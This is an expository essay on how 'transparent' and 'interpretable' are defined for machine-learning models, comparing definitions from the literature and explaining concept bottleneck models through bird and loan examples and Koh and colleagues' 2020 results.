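# Transparency and interpretability in machine-learning models, and what concept-based methods offer on each

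## What do "transparent" and "interpretable" mean when said of a model?

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples. After this fitting, called training, the model takes an input such as a photograph or a loan application and returns an output such as a label or a score. Engineers, doctors, judges and regulators often want a model to be transparent and interpretable, mostly because they cannot tell from a record of correct outputs how the model arrives at an output or when it will go wrong. Roughly, a model is transparent to the extent that people can see its internal workings, and interpretable to the extent that people can understand its behaviour. Researchers have no agreed definition of either word, and many use the two interchangeably. Concept-based methods try to make a model more transparent, more interpretable or both, by tying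 numbers inside it to properties that people already have words for.

### A bird classifier

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained a neural network to name the species of a bird in a photograph. They started with Inception V3, an image-recognition network already trained on the general photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird pictures covering 200 species. Each picture has labels for 312 visual attributes, which Koh and colleagues reduced to 112 yes-or-no attributes, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026).

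The network receives a picture 299 pixels on a side, or about 268,000 numbers (three colour values per pixel). It multiplies these by its parameters (the numbers that training has fixed), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats the process on the results, layer after layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, though anyone who has the file can print out every value in them.

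Suppose the network labels a photo "Savannah sparrow". Anyone with the model file can see the parameters, the intermediate values and the steps of calculation behind that label. But reading through the parameters doesn't much help them understand what the network does, so they may still be unable to say why this photo got this label, or guess what the label would be if the bird had a plain breast.

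A birdwatcher would explain an identification by naming properties of the bird. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), which reports an experiment on how people use concept bottleneck models, uses six such properties to separate two similar species. "Yellow nape", "yellow breast" and "solid belly" point to Le Conte's sparrow, while "brown crown", "white throat" and "striped breast" point to the Savannah sparrow. A property becomes a *concept* in the technical sense when someone matches it to a quantity inside a model, so that a particular number represents "striped breast", for example. A concept bottleneck model has such numbers by design, because it first predicts the concepts and then predicts the species from them. Other methods search for them in a network that has already been trained.

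People can also leave the network unchanged and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an explanation made for a finished model that was not built to supply one. The system in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) completes sentences such as "This is a Downy Woodpecker because...", and its training favours sentences that mention features peculiar to the species. For a white pelican it produced "long neck" and "orange beak". Both are true of pelicans, but a classifier might have relied on the water in the background instead.

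### Faithful explanations

A *faithful* explanation matches what the model actually computes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without being faithful. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, a second model built to explain such a model could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule that a person is likely to be arrested because they are black. That explanation would be false, because the original model does not use race.

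Rudin adds that an explanation with perfect fidelity to the whole model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses a weaker standard for models made of if-then rules, counting an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of some rule that the case satisfied. If the rule is "deny when income is below 5K", then "income below 5K and age 20 or under" passes, although the rule doesn't mention age. The paper justifies this by pointing out that splitting the rule in two by age would give an equivalent model. An explanation that meets this standard can still fall far short of the definition of fidelity in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), which requires an explanation to be correct and also complete,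 so that it gives enough information to compute the output for any given input.

### Lipton's taxonomy

Much of the later debate about terms goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton objected that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what that meant. Some of these claims were about transparency, or how the model works, and the others were about post-hoc explanation, or what else a user can learn from the model. Lipton then divided transparency according to what a person is supposed to understand.

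*Simulatability* concerns the entire model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people's judgments of it can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Anyone could follow a single case down a decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions of each case, even though the whole tree can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

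*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning, as when a node in a medical decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. This rules out models that run on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton warns that plain meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The warning also applies to concept-based methods, because many of them end in a linear formula, and the weight on "striped breast" will depend on which other concepts the model includes.

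*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that the fitting procedure converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. This property has little to do with the other two, since a person can understand how a computer found a formula without being able to follow the formula itself.

Koh's bird network is far from simulatable. It is slightly more decomposable than one might expect, because its inputs are ordinary pixels, but the values in its hidden layers have no plain meaning. It also lacks algorithmic transparency, because Koh and colleagues trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections and has no guarantee for networks of this kind.

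Lipton disputed the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, arguing that it depends on the notion of interpretability. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton therefore advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition first and then show that the model meets it. Lipton was also cautious about post-hoc explanation. It does not reduce accuracy, and it is the only sense in which human decision-makers are interpretable, but a developer who tunes explanations to please their readers may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

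Lipton treats transparency as one of two ways to achieve interpretability. Lipton's transparency depends throughout on human understanding; it involves "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works". If Koh and colleagues published every parameter of the bird network, it would still be a black box on this account, because nobody could work through it. Lipton has no separate term for whether a model's parameters have been published.

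### Conflicting definitions

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, keep Lipton's three subdivisions but bring the two words closer in meaning. They call a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". In the same subsection, they describe interpretability as the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and add that this feature "is also expressed as transparency". This usage makes it easy to contrast models that people can understand unaided with models that need an explanation added later, but awkward to describe a simple model that a company keeps secret, which people could understand by itself if they had access to it.

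*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems. A system is *opaque* when the user cannot see the mechanism that maps inputs to outputs, and *interpretable* when the user can both see the mechanism and understand it mathematically. A *comprehensible* system produces symbols, usually words, from which the user can work out how the output relates to the input. A system can be both opaque and comprehensible. The paper's example is a doctor who gives a patient a few high-level indicators from the tests and gives colleagues the technical argument.

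Markus and colleagues rejected this separation as unnecessary in practice. They reason that if a model's inner workings are inaccessible, explanations of it will be less accurate, and measuring fidelity will reveal the loss. That may be good enough for a hospital comparing explanation tools, but it is less convincing as a general argument. Fidelity is a property of an explanation, whereas access concerns who may examine the model. Rudin's arrest example also suggests that matching outputs alone cannot establish fidelity, so checking it properly requires looking inside the model.

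Other papers define the terms differently again. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "explicability" for making a model's properties open to inspection, and "transparency" for a human's ability to understand the model's behaviour mechanistically. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey about large language models, nearly reverses this by defining transparency in terms of disclosed parameters and observable components, and interpretability as the extent to which people can directly understand the internals. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) and *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on medical AI, both reverse Lipton's order by making transparency the general term and interpretability a component of it. In *Before the Clinic*, interpretability includes the ability to predict a system's result, and a separate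 term, "understandability", covers knowledge of how the system works.

In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect those workings with existing scientific knowledge. It also lists four other matters that bear on a full understanding of a model: access (whether anyone can query it), openness (whether the developers released the parameters and code), documentation, and reproducibility. It describes these as axes "orthogonal to mechanistic interpretability", the analysis of a model's computations in terms of basic processes. With this vocabulary, a physicist can describe a model as simple in structure and well documented but closed to outsiders. The axes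 are less independent than "orthogonal" suggests, though, since Gambhir and colleagues also hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple it is.

The table compares the main definitions. The last column applies each one to the same case, a deep network whose developers have published all its parameters but whose calculation nobody can follow.

| Source | "Transparent" | "Interpretable" | Is the published network transparent? |
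|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A person understands the whole model, its parts or its training | Transparent, or open to post-hoc explanation | No |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Understandable by itself | Makes sense to a human observer | No |
| Doran and colleagues | The opposite of opaque: users can see the mechanism and learn from inspecting it | Users can see, study and understand the mathematical mapping | No |
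| Hohensinner and colleagues | Parameters disclosed, other components observable | People can directly understand the internals | Yes, as far as the parameters go |
| *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* | Mechanisms accessible and understandable to people without technical background | Experts in the subject can understand the outputs | No |
| Gambhir and colleagues | No separate definition; access and openness are axes of their own | People can understand or approximate the inner workings | Open, but barely interpretable |

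Practitioners do not agree either. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, and 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. The sample is small, but the research literature also contains definitions that tie interpretability to a model's internals. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) reports that Biran and Cotton restrict the word to a model's internal operations, so a system can justify its outputs to a user without being interpretable.

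### Secrecy and complexity

"Black box" and "opaque" have a related ambiguity. Rudin distinguishes a black box that is too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary, and notes that some models are both. Outsiders can try to analyse a complicated public model piece by piece, since they at least know which variables go in and what form the calculation takes, but they may not even be able to submit a test case to a simple model that is secret. On the evidence available, Rudin places COMPAS in the simple but secret group. American courts use this commercial score in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again.

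Publishing a model ends its secrecy but doesn't reduce its complexity. Gambhir and colleagues compare a deep network with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could predict in principle by reading the code, but not in practice. Simplifying a model makes it easier to follow for people who have access to it, but doesn't give anyone else access. Secrecy and complexity can also reinforce each other as causes of opacity. Competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, so, as Rudin observes, its owner has a reason to make it complicated.

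Hohensinner and colleagues place language models on a range from fully open to entirely closed, with many developers disclosing only some of the internals. An observer would need to see much more than the parameters, including the filters applied before and after the model runs and its calls to outside tools. A developer can also release the parameters but withhold the training data, so that users can inspect them but cannot trace where they came from.

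### The usage from here on

From here on, *transparency* means how far people can see a model's internal workings: its parameters, intermediate values and steps of calculation. *Interpretability* means how far a given person can understand the model's behaviour, for instance by predicting its output or saying why it gave that output. *Opacity* is a lack of transparency, and any use of the word has to specify whether the cause is secrecy or complexity. Transparency and interpretability are hardest to separate when the cause is complexity. A published deep network is transparent in that anyone can inspect each value, but it remains opaque to the extent that no one can survey the steps as a whole.

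Zhong and colleagues use the two words in much this way, for models whose owners want to give reasons for each decision while keeping the full model hidden. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks make a similar distinction under different names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from input-output pairs and treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal values and the parameters that produce them.

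Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, have put the predictive part of interpretability into a formula. In simplified notation, let *f* be the model and *h* the user's own mental model of it, and let τ translate inputs and outputs into terms the user knows. The user can predict the model if, for every input *x*,

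*h*(τ(*x*)) = τ(*f*(*x*)).

On the left side of the equation, a person reads "striped breast, white throat" and expects a Savannah sparrow. On the right, the network runs on the photo and the person reads the label. If the two sides agree on every photo, the person can predict the network's output without seeing inside *f*. The equation also depends on who *h* is, because a beginner may not be able to predict a model that an ornithologist can.

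Barbiero and colleagues consider this condition essential but insufficient. Nobody can check it exhaustively, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. The translation also has to preserve meaning, so that "red" in the model refers to what the user calls red. And a user might predict every output correctly without understanding the model's internal behaviour. This last problem is largely one of transparency as defined above. The translation problem is central to concept-based methods, because a user who reads "striped breast" next to a number relies on the number to mean that and nothing else.

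This is also the main reason to keep the two standards apart. We can test readers to find out whether naming a quantity inside a model helps them, but we have to inspect the model to find out whether people can see how it computed that quantity. In the usual concept-based bird classifier, a deep network still computes the value for "striped breast". If one word covered both standards, an experiment in which birdwatchers predicted the labels well could be mistaken for evidence that the model's workings were visible. Lipton's finer terms remain useful within this division. Decomposability in particular is close to the goal of concept-based methods, which try to use values with plain meanings where an ordinary network has values with none.

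## Can a model have one property without the other?

A model can be transparent without being interpretable, or the reverse. People who can inspect every part of a model often cannot predict what it will do. The reverse case is less clear-cut. People can sometimes give a true reason for a decision made by a model they have never seen inside, but they usually understand only single decisions.

### Visible but not understood

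Suppose a bank sorts loan applications with a twenty-question decision tree like Lipton's, using yes-or-no features such as "income below 5K" or "owns a home". In a full tree, every application goes through all 20 tests. Each test doubles the number of branches, so the number of endpoints, or leaves, is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Each leaf is labelled "approve" or "refuse". If the bank publishes the tree, a clerk can check any single decision in 20 steps. But reading every leaf at one per second would take twelve days without a break, and the clerk might still not know whether the tree favours homeowners.

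Even for a single application, the path through the tree only partly explains the decision, because many of its 20 conditions may have made no difference. To find the ones that mattered, the clerk would have to change each answer in turn and follow 20 more paths, and there are another 190 ways to change two answers at once. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes a related objection to definitions of transparency that require only that a person can trace one input to one output. (Creel thinks Lipton's definition of simulatability can be read this way.) A very complicated program may have one easy path, such as the one that immediately produces an error message, and tracing it reveals little about the rest of the program.

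Even a tree this large can follow a simple rule. Suppose it refuses exactly those applications with an odd number of "yes" answers. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so the tree needs all of its million leaves. Anyone who knows the rule can still predict every decision, but someone who has only the tree probably can't. Most trees of this size have no such rule, because there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the leaves and only enough short descriptions to cover at most a tiny fraction of them.

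A model can also be small and still make no sense to its readers. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a sparse linear model, which adds up only a few weighted inputs, when those inputs are embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that another model has computed from the raw data. The whole formula might be

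score = 0.8·*z*₁₇ − 1.3·*z*₂₀₄ + 0.4·*z*₃₁₁.

Anyone can work out this formula by hand. But if nobody knows what *z*₁₇ measures, nobody can tell from the formula which cases will score highly, and Sokol and Vogt think no form of reasoning would help much. In Lipton's terms, the formula is simulatable but not decomposable.

Neural networks with published weights combine both difficulties. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks that it had trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as test cases for people who try to work out how networks compute their outputs. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, few enough to print on a few pages. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32. Full understanding is a demanding standard, since anyone who knows the task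 can guess much of what a well-trained network will output. But the result does show how little people can learn from the parameters alone, even when there are only a few hundred.

Watching the training doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish *prediction opacity*, not knowing what patterns a trained network relies on, from *learning opacity*, not understanding how training produced the network. A network's designers can record every change to every weight and still be surprised by events such as "grokking", where a network starts to do well on new examples long after memorising its training examples. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds back into later updates, and the course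 of training depends on the particular data. They suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, because removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn.

### Understood but not visible

A lender may want the opposite arrangement, in which applicants get true reasons and competitors learn as little as possible about the model. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. But a competitor can send in made-up applications and use the answers to train a copy of the model. This is called a *model extraction attack*, and explanations make it easier. If a lender says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was below 5K, the competitor learns what happens to everyone with an income below 5K. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders who cannot protect simple models will keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations.

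Their method, Faithful Defense, protects models made of if-then rules, where the lender refuses an application if it meets every condition of at least one rule. Because their definition of faithfulness allows an explanation to add conditions that the rule doesn't contain, the method picks additions that make the explanation apply to as few people as possible:

minimise supp(rule + added conditions), with at most *l* added conditions,

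where supp counts the people in the training data who meet every condition in the explanation.

Suppose that 100 past applicants had an income below 5K, and that a new applicant with such an income is also 20 years old and unemployed, with savings below 5K. The program first adds "age 20 or under" to the explanation because this excludes 85 of the 100, more than either of the other conditions would. Of the remaining 15, "unemployed" excludes nine and "savings below 5K" excludes three, so the program adds "unemployed" next. The applicant receives an explanation that fits six past applicants instead of 100. This procedure always excludes at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many people as the best possible choice would. An exact solver can find the best choice, usually within seconds. When a later applicant fits an explanation that the lender has already given, the program reuses it, so competitors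 learn nothing new.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with between 480 and 10,459 records. They simulated attackers who could each submit 2,000 applications and who knew how common each feature was, but not how the features were related. In the most aggressive strategy, the attacker usually took a refused application and moved one frequently mentioned feature just past the limit given in the explanation. On all three datasets, explanations from Faithful Defense covered fewer of the refused cases in held-out data than either the bare rules or rules padded with random conditions. The attackers' copies also generally matched the original model less well on the two larger datasets, although the advantage was less clear on the smallest. In some runs, attackers who received these explanations did about as badly as attackers who received none. Zhong and colleagues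 acknowledge that no defence of this kind is complete, because an attacker with enough queries can build a good copy from the decisions alone.

The paper also compares its explanations with those from LIME, a tool that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. Zhong and colleagues used each method's explanations to classify the held-out cases and counted how often they flagged a case that the model had not. This false positive rate was between 3% and 20% for LIME and zero for Faithful Defense. Faithful Defense scores zero by definition, because anyone who meets all the conditions in a faithful explanation also meets the rule inside it. The bare rules and randomly padded rules scored zero too. The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage, because its explanations are only meant to hold near the case they explain. The difference is still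 real, because an applicant can rely on a faithful explanation to hold for anyone else who fits it.

These experiments involved no people, so they can't show that applicants would understand the explanations, and there is reason to expect misunderstanding. The applicant in the example might read "income below 5K, age 20 or under, unemployed" and decide to wait until turning 21. The lender would refuse again, because age was never in the rule. The added conditions protect the model by hiding which condition mattered. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't offer *recourse*, meaning advice on what to change to get a different decision, partly because such advice would reveal which features the model uses. The applicant gets a true and sufficient reason for the refusal but can't use it to work out what would have led to an approval.

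The paper has "transparent" in its title, but Zhong and colleagues are mainly trying to protect the model's *decision boundary*, the line between the cases it refuses and the ones it accepts. The boundary is part of the model's behaviour, and a competitor's copy could reproduce it with completely different internal workings. Someone who could predict every decision would understand that behaviour very well without having seen any of the model's parts, but the lender would have lost what it wanted to protect. So such a lender can let outsiders understand individual decisions, but not the model's behaviour as a whole.

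### Does understanding require transparency?

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehension. They take a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context).

This separates three ingredients, though it can't be used to calculate anything. Transparency is what people can inspect in the model. Context includes the purpose of the model and what its audience already knows. Reasoning is how a person, an algorithm or both together turn the visible parts into understanding for that audience. Given the bank's published tree, for example, a program could pull out a few short rules, or compare two neighbouring leaves to find a change that would reverse a decision. People who reason about a tree unaided can easily go wrong. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues (2022) in which people who looked at a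 drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which isn't necessarily correct.

The large tree and the embedding formula are good evidence that transparency is not sufficient for interpretability. Whether it is necessary is less clear. Applicants who get a reason from Faithful Defense have never seen the model, but the program that writes the reason reads the rules directly. Sokol and Vogt allow for this, since they hold that explanations extracted from a transparent model are truthful even when a separate algorithm produces them afterwards. On this reading, some person or program must be able to inspect the model, but the person who receives the explanation need not.

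Post-hoc counterfactuals are a harder case for the claim. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with an income of 6K, the bank would have approved this loan". To find one, a program only has to submit altered applications until the answer changes. The explanation is true whatever is inside the model, because the model did give that answer. Sokol and Vogt themselves call such explanations truthful, but point out that they are partial and don't carry over to other cases. If applications had 20 yes-or-no features, an investigator could submit all 1,048,576 possible ones and learn exactly how the bank's system behaves, without learning whether it runs on a decision tree, a neural network or something else.

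Transparency is therefore not strictly necessary for predicting what a model does, but it is necessary for knowing how the model does it. Sokol and Vogt may have meant only this narrower claim, since they call transparency a prerequisite for understanding "the operation of its parts or as a whole". The two claims differ less in practice, because no one can test a bird classifier on every possible photograph, and an investigator who tests a few thousand could easily miss a rule that applies only to a rare combination of features.

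When a model is secret, an applicant also usually can't tell whether an explanation of its decision is faithful. If the lender approves someone else who meets every condition the explanation gives for refusal, the explanation must be false or the model must have changed. But however many refusals match the explanation, a different rule could have produced them. To confirm the explanation, someone other than the lender would have to inspect the model.

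### Visible to whom, and at what level?

The lender's own staff can read the rules, so one model can be transparent to its owner and opaque to everyone else. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to an agent. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes knowing them all impossible. The relevant elements can also vary from person to person. One reader of a mathematical proof may consider a step important to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to state.

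Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. Creel disagrees about the speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can study the code and the logs afterwards. People can't follow these simulations because of the number of steps and the way they interact, and slowing the computer down wouldn't help with either. The decision tree is an example, since it can be too large to survey even if it never runs.

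In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif treats opacity as a relation between a system and the people who try to understand it. Opacity depends on what a particular person knows and wants to find out, and on how much information humans in general can process. This account fits interpretability well but fits access less well, because whether a bank has published its decision tree doesn't depend on who is reading it.

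Greif also distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents. Simplifying a model may help us understand how it operates, but Greif argues that it won't necessarily reveal what the model represents, because computers build every kind of model from the same basic operations. The numbers inside a computer model are more like letters of the alphabet, which have no meaning until they are part of a word, than like brush strokes in a painting, which can depict something on their own. Inspecting *z*₁₇ therefore doesn't reveal what it measures, and concept-based methods need an outside source, such as human labels, to connect a number with a word.

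Creel asks what people need to see and distinguishes three forms of transparency. The analysis is about systems that puzzle even skilled users, so it leaves out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training.

*Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out as a whole. Climate models often lack it. Their programmers join many smaller models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and add local fixes, or "kludges", that have no basis in theory but make the combination run. As a result, a tidy description of the model may no longer match what the program does.

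*Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors.

*Run transparency* means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their measurements. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal such an error, since both may be correct.

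Creel argues that having one of these forms of transparency doesn't guarantee having another. A person can trace an image through every layer of a published neural network and still not know the rules by which the network classifies images, so functional transparency is missing. An applicant who receives a reason from Faithful Defense has a small piece of functional transparency but can't see the code or the run.

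In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) question the common assumption that people who can see a system can know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that an organisation can satisfy a demand for openness by releasing so much material that nobody can find the important parts. A bank might do the same by publishing a decision tree with a million leaves. Another is that the published version of a system that keeps learning may soon be out of date. They also cite image-recognition systems that mislabelled or failed to detect people with dark skin. Engineers could not say precisely where the problems arose, even with total access to the designs.

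They recommend looking across the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software instead of only inside the software. This is mainly an argument about accountability, and it gives good reasons to think that disclosure isn't enough, but it doesn't show that disclosure is useless. In the cosmology example, comparing outputs revealed that something was wrong, but the scientists had to check implementation details before the two packages fully agreed.

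### Trusting an instrument without opening it

People routinely rely on instruments whose workings they can't explain, so one might ask why models should be different. Humphreys mentions a long-standing dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that trust can rest on evidence other than an understanding of the workings. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, the view that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't understand how it works.

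One example is a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails by eye. Researchers then trained a neural network on the volunteers' classifications and ran it on the full archive. The network flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and experts confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because the experts could check each picture themselves. But nearly a third of the flagged trails remained unconfirmed, so the reliability of the final catalogue depended heavily on the experts' checks.

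Doboszewski and Elder set conditions on this kind of trust. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method on problems that other methods have already answered. If they want to use it beyond those problems, its results should agree with independent evidence.

Failures are harder to deal with when a model is opaque. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that estimated the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy, to within about 10%. When its developers trained it on galaxies from one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, and the network's opacity made it hard to establish why. The same difficulty can arise without machine learning. None of the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all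 eleven observational constraints, and astronomers can't tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods.

These arguments support trust without transparency, but trusting a model isn't the same as understanding it. An astronomer may have excellent grounds for relying on the asteroid classifier and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular streak. That matters little for an asteroid catalogue, but Doboszewski and Elder accept that it matters more in a courtroom, where people may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about them.

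Independent checks are also easier to arrange in some sciences than in others. Astronomers can go back to a Hubble picture that a classifier passed over, but particle physicists can't recover a collision that they never saved. Creel reports that detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions per second, that software discards all but about 100, and that physicists there have considered using deep learning for the sorting. Some of them called the change "a nightmare", because they want to check and understand the algorithm that makes the selection.

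## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and which parts of it can be seen?

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from the values of named concepts. Researchers were building such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. In 2020 Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a simple method for turning any deep network into a concept bottleneck model, and measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

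### From input to concepts to answer

Let *x* be the input, for example the pixels of a photo. The concept encoder *g* turns *x* into a list of *k* concept values, and the task head *f* turns those values into the answer:

*c* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*c*), so *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The concept layer is a bottleneck because the head receives only the concept values. In the bird model, the network reduces about 268,000 pixel values to 112 concept values, and the head can't use any information in the photo that those values leave out. To build such a model, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one of its layers to *k* units, and adds a term to the training objective that trains each unit to match the human labels for one concept. Every training example therefore needs a label for each concept as well as the right answer, but the trained model needs only the input.

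Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures error. A bottleneck has two. The concept loss *L*_C compares the encoder's values with the human concept labels, and the task loss *L*_Y compares the head's answer with the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns to predict the labels from photos, and the head learns to predict species from the human labels. The head first receives the encoder's values when the finished model runs.
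- *Sequential* training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising *L*_Y + λ·*L*_C, added up over all examples and concepts. The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero the result is an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

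The choice of training method affects what the head's weights represent. After independent training, the weight on "striped chest" reflects how the annotators' labels relate to the species. The other two methods fit the head to the encoder's scores, and joint training can also shift those scores to improve the final answer. The scores may then carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call *leakage*.

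### Following and correcting one prediction

Suppose a small bottleneck decides whether a photo shows a Savannah sparrow, using three concepts and a linear head. (The numbers are invented.) The encoder returns 0.2 for "striped chest", 0.9 for "warm eyebrow" and 0.6 for "white throat". The head's weights are +3, −2 and +1. The score is

3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = −0.6,

and the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)) converts it to a probability of 0.35. The model leans against the Savannah sparrow, mainly because the eyebrow contributes −1.8. A reader can also work out what would have tipped the decision. With the other values unchanged, the probability passes one half if "striped chest" rises above 0.4 or "warm eyebrow" falls below 0.6.

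Now a birdwatcher looks at the photo, sees that the chest is plainly striped, and changes the first value to 1. The head recomputes:

3 × 1 − 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8,

which gives a probability of 0.86. This is an *intervention*. The encoder plays no part in the second calculation, and the other two concept values stay where they were.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A *ground-truth intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, as the birdwatcher did. A *do-intervention* sets a concept to a chosen constant whatever the photo shows, and researchers use it to estimate the concept's average effect on the answer. In the example, switching "striped chest" from 0 to 1 always adds 3 to the score, but the change in probability depends on the values of the other two concepts.

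Intervening on the real bird models was less straightforward because, after sequential or joint training, the head takes raw scores that can be any number, so no value obviously means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also trained a joint model whose head took probabilities between 0 and 1. Interventions worked better on this model, but without them it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the usual joint model.

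### The experiments of 2020

The first task was to grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The data contained 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, with each observation covering one knee at one visit. Severity ran from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts were features that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The encoder was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the head was a small three-layer neural network. The second task was to identify birds, and it used a linear head.

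| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

RMSE (root-mean-square error) measures the typical size of an error, in grades for the second column and in standard deviations for the third. The standard network has no concept layer, so its concept figures measure how well a linear formula, fitted after training, could recover the concepts from its hidden layers.

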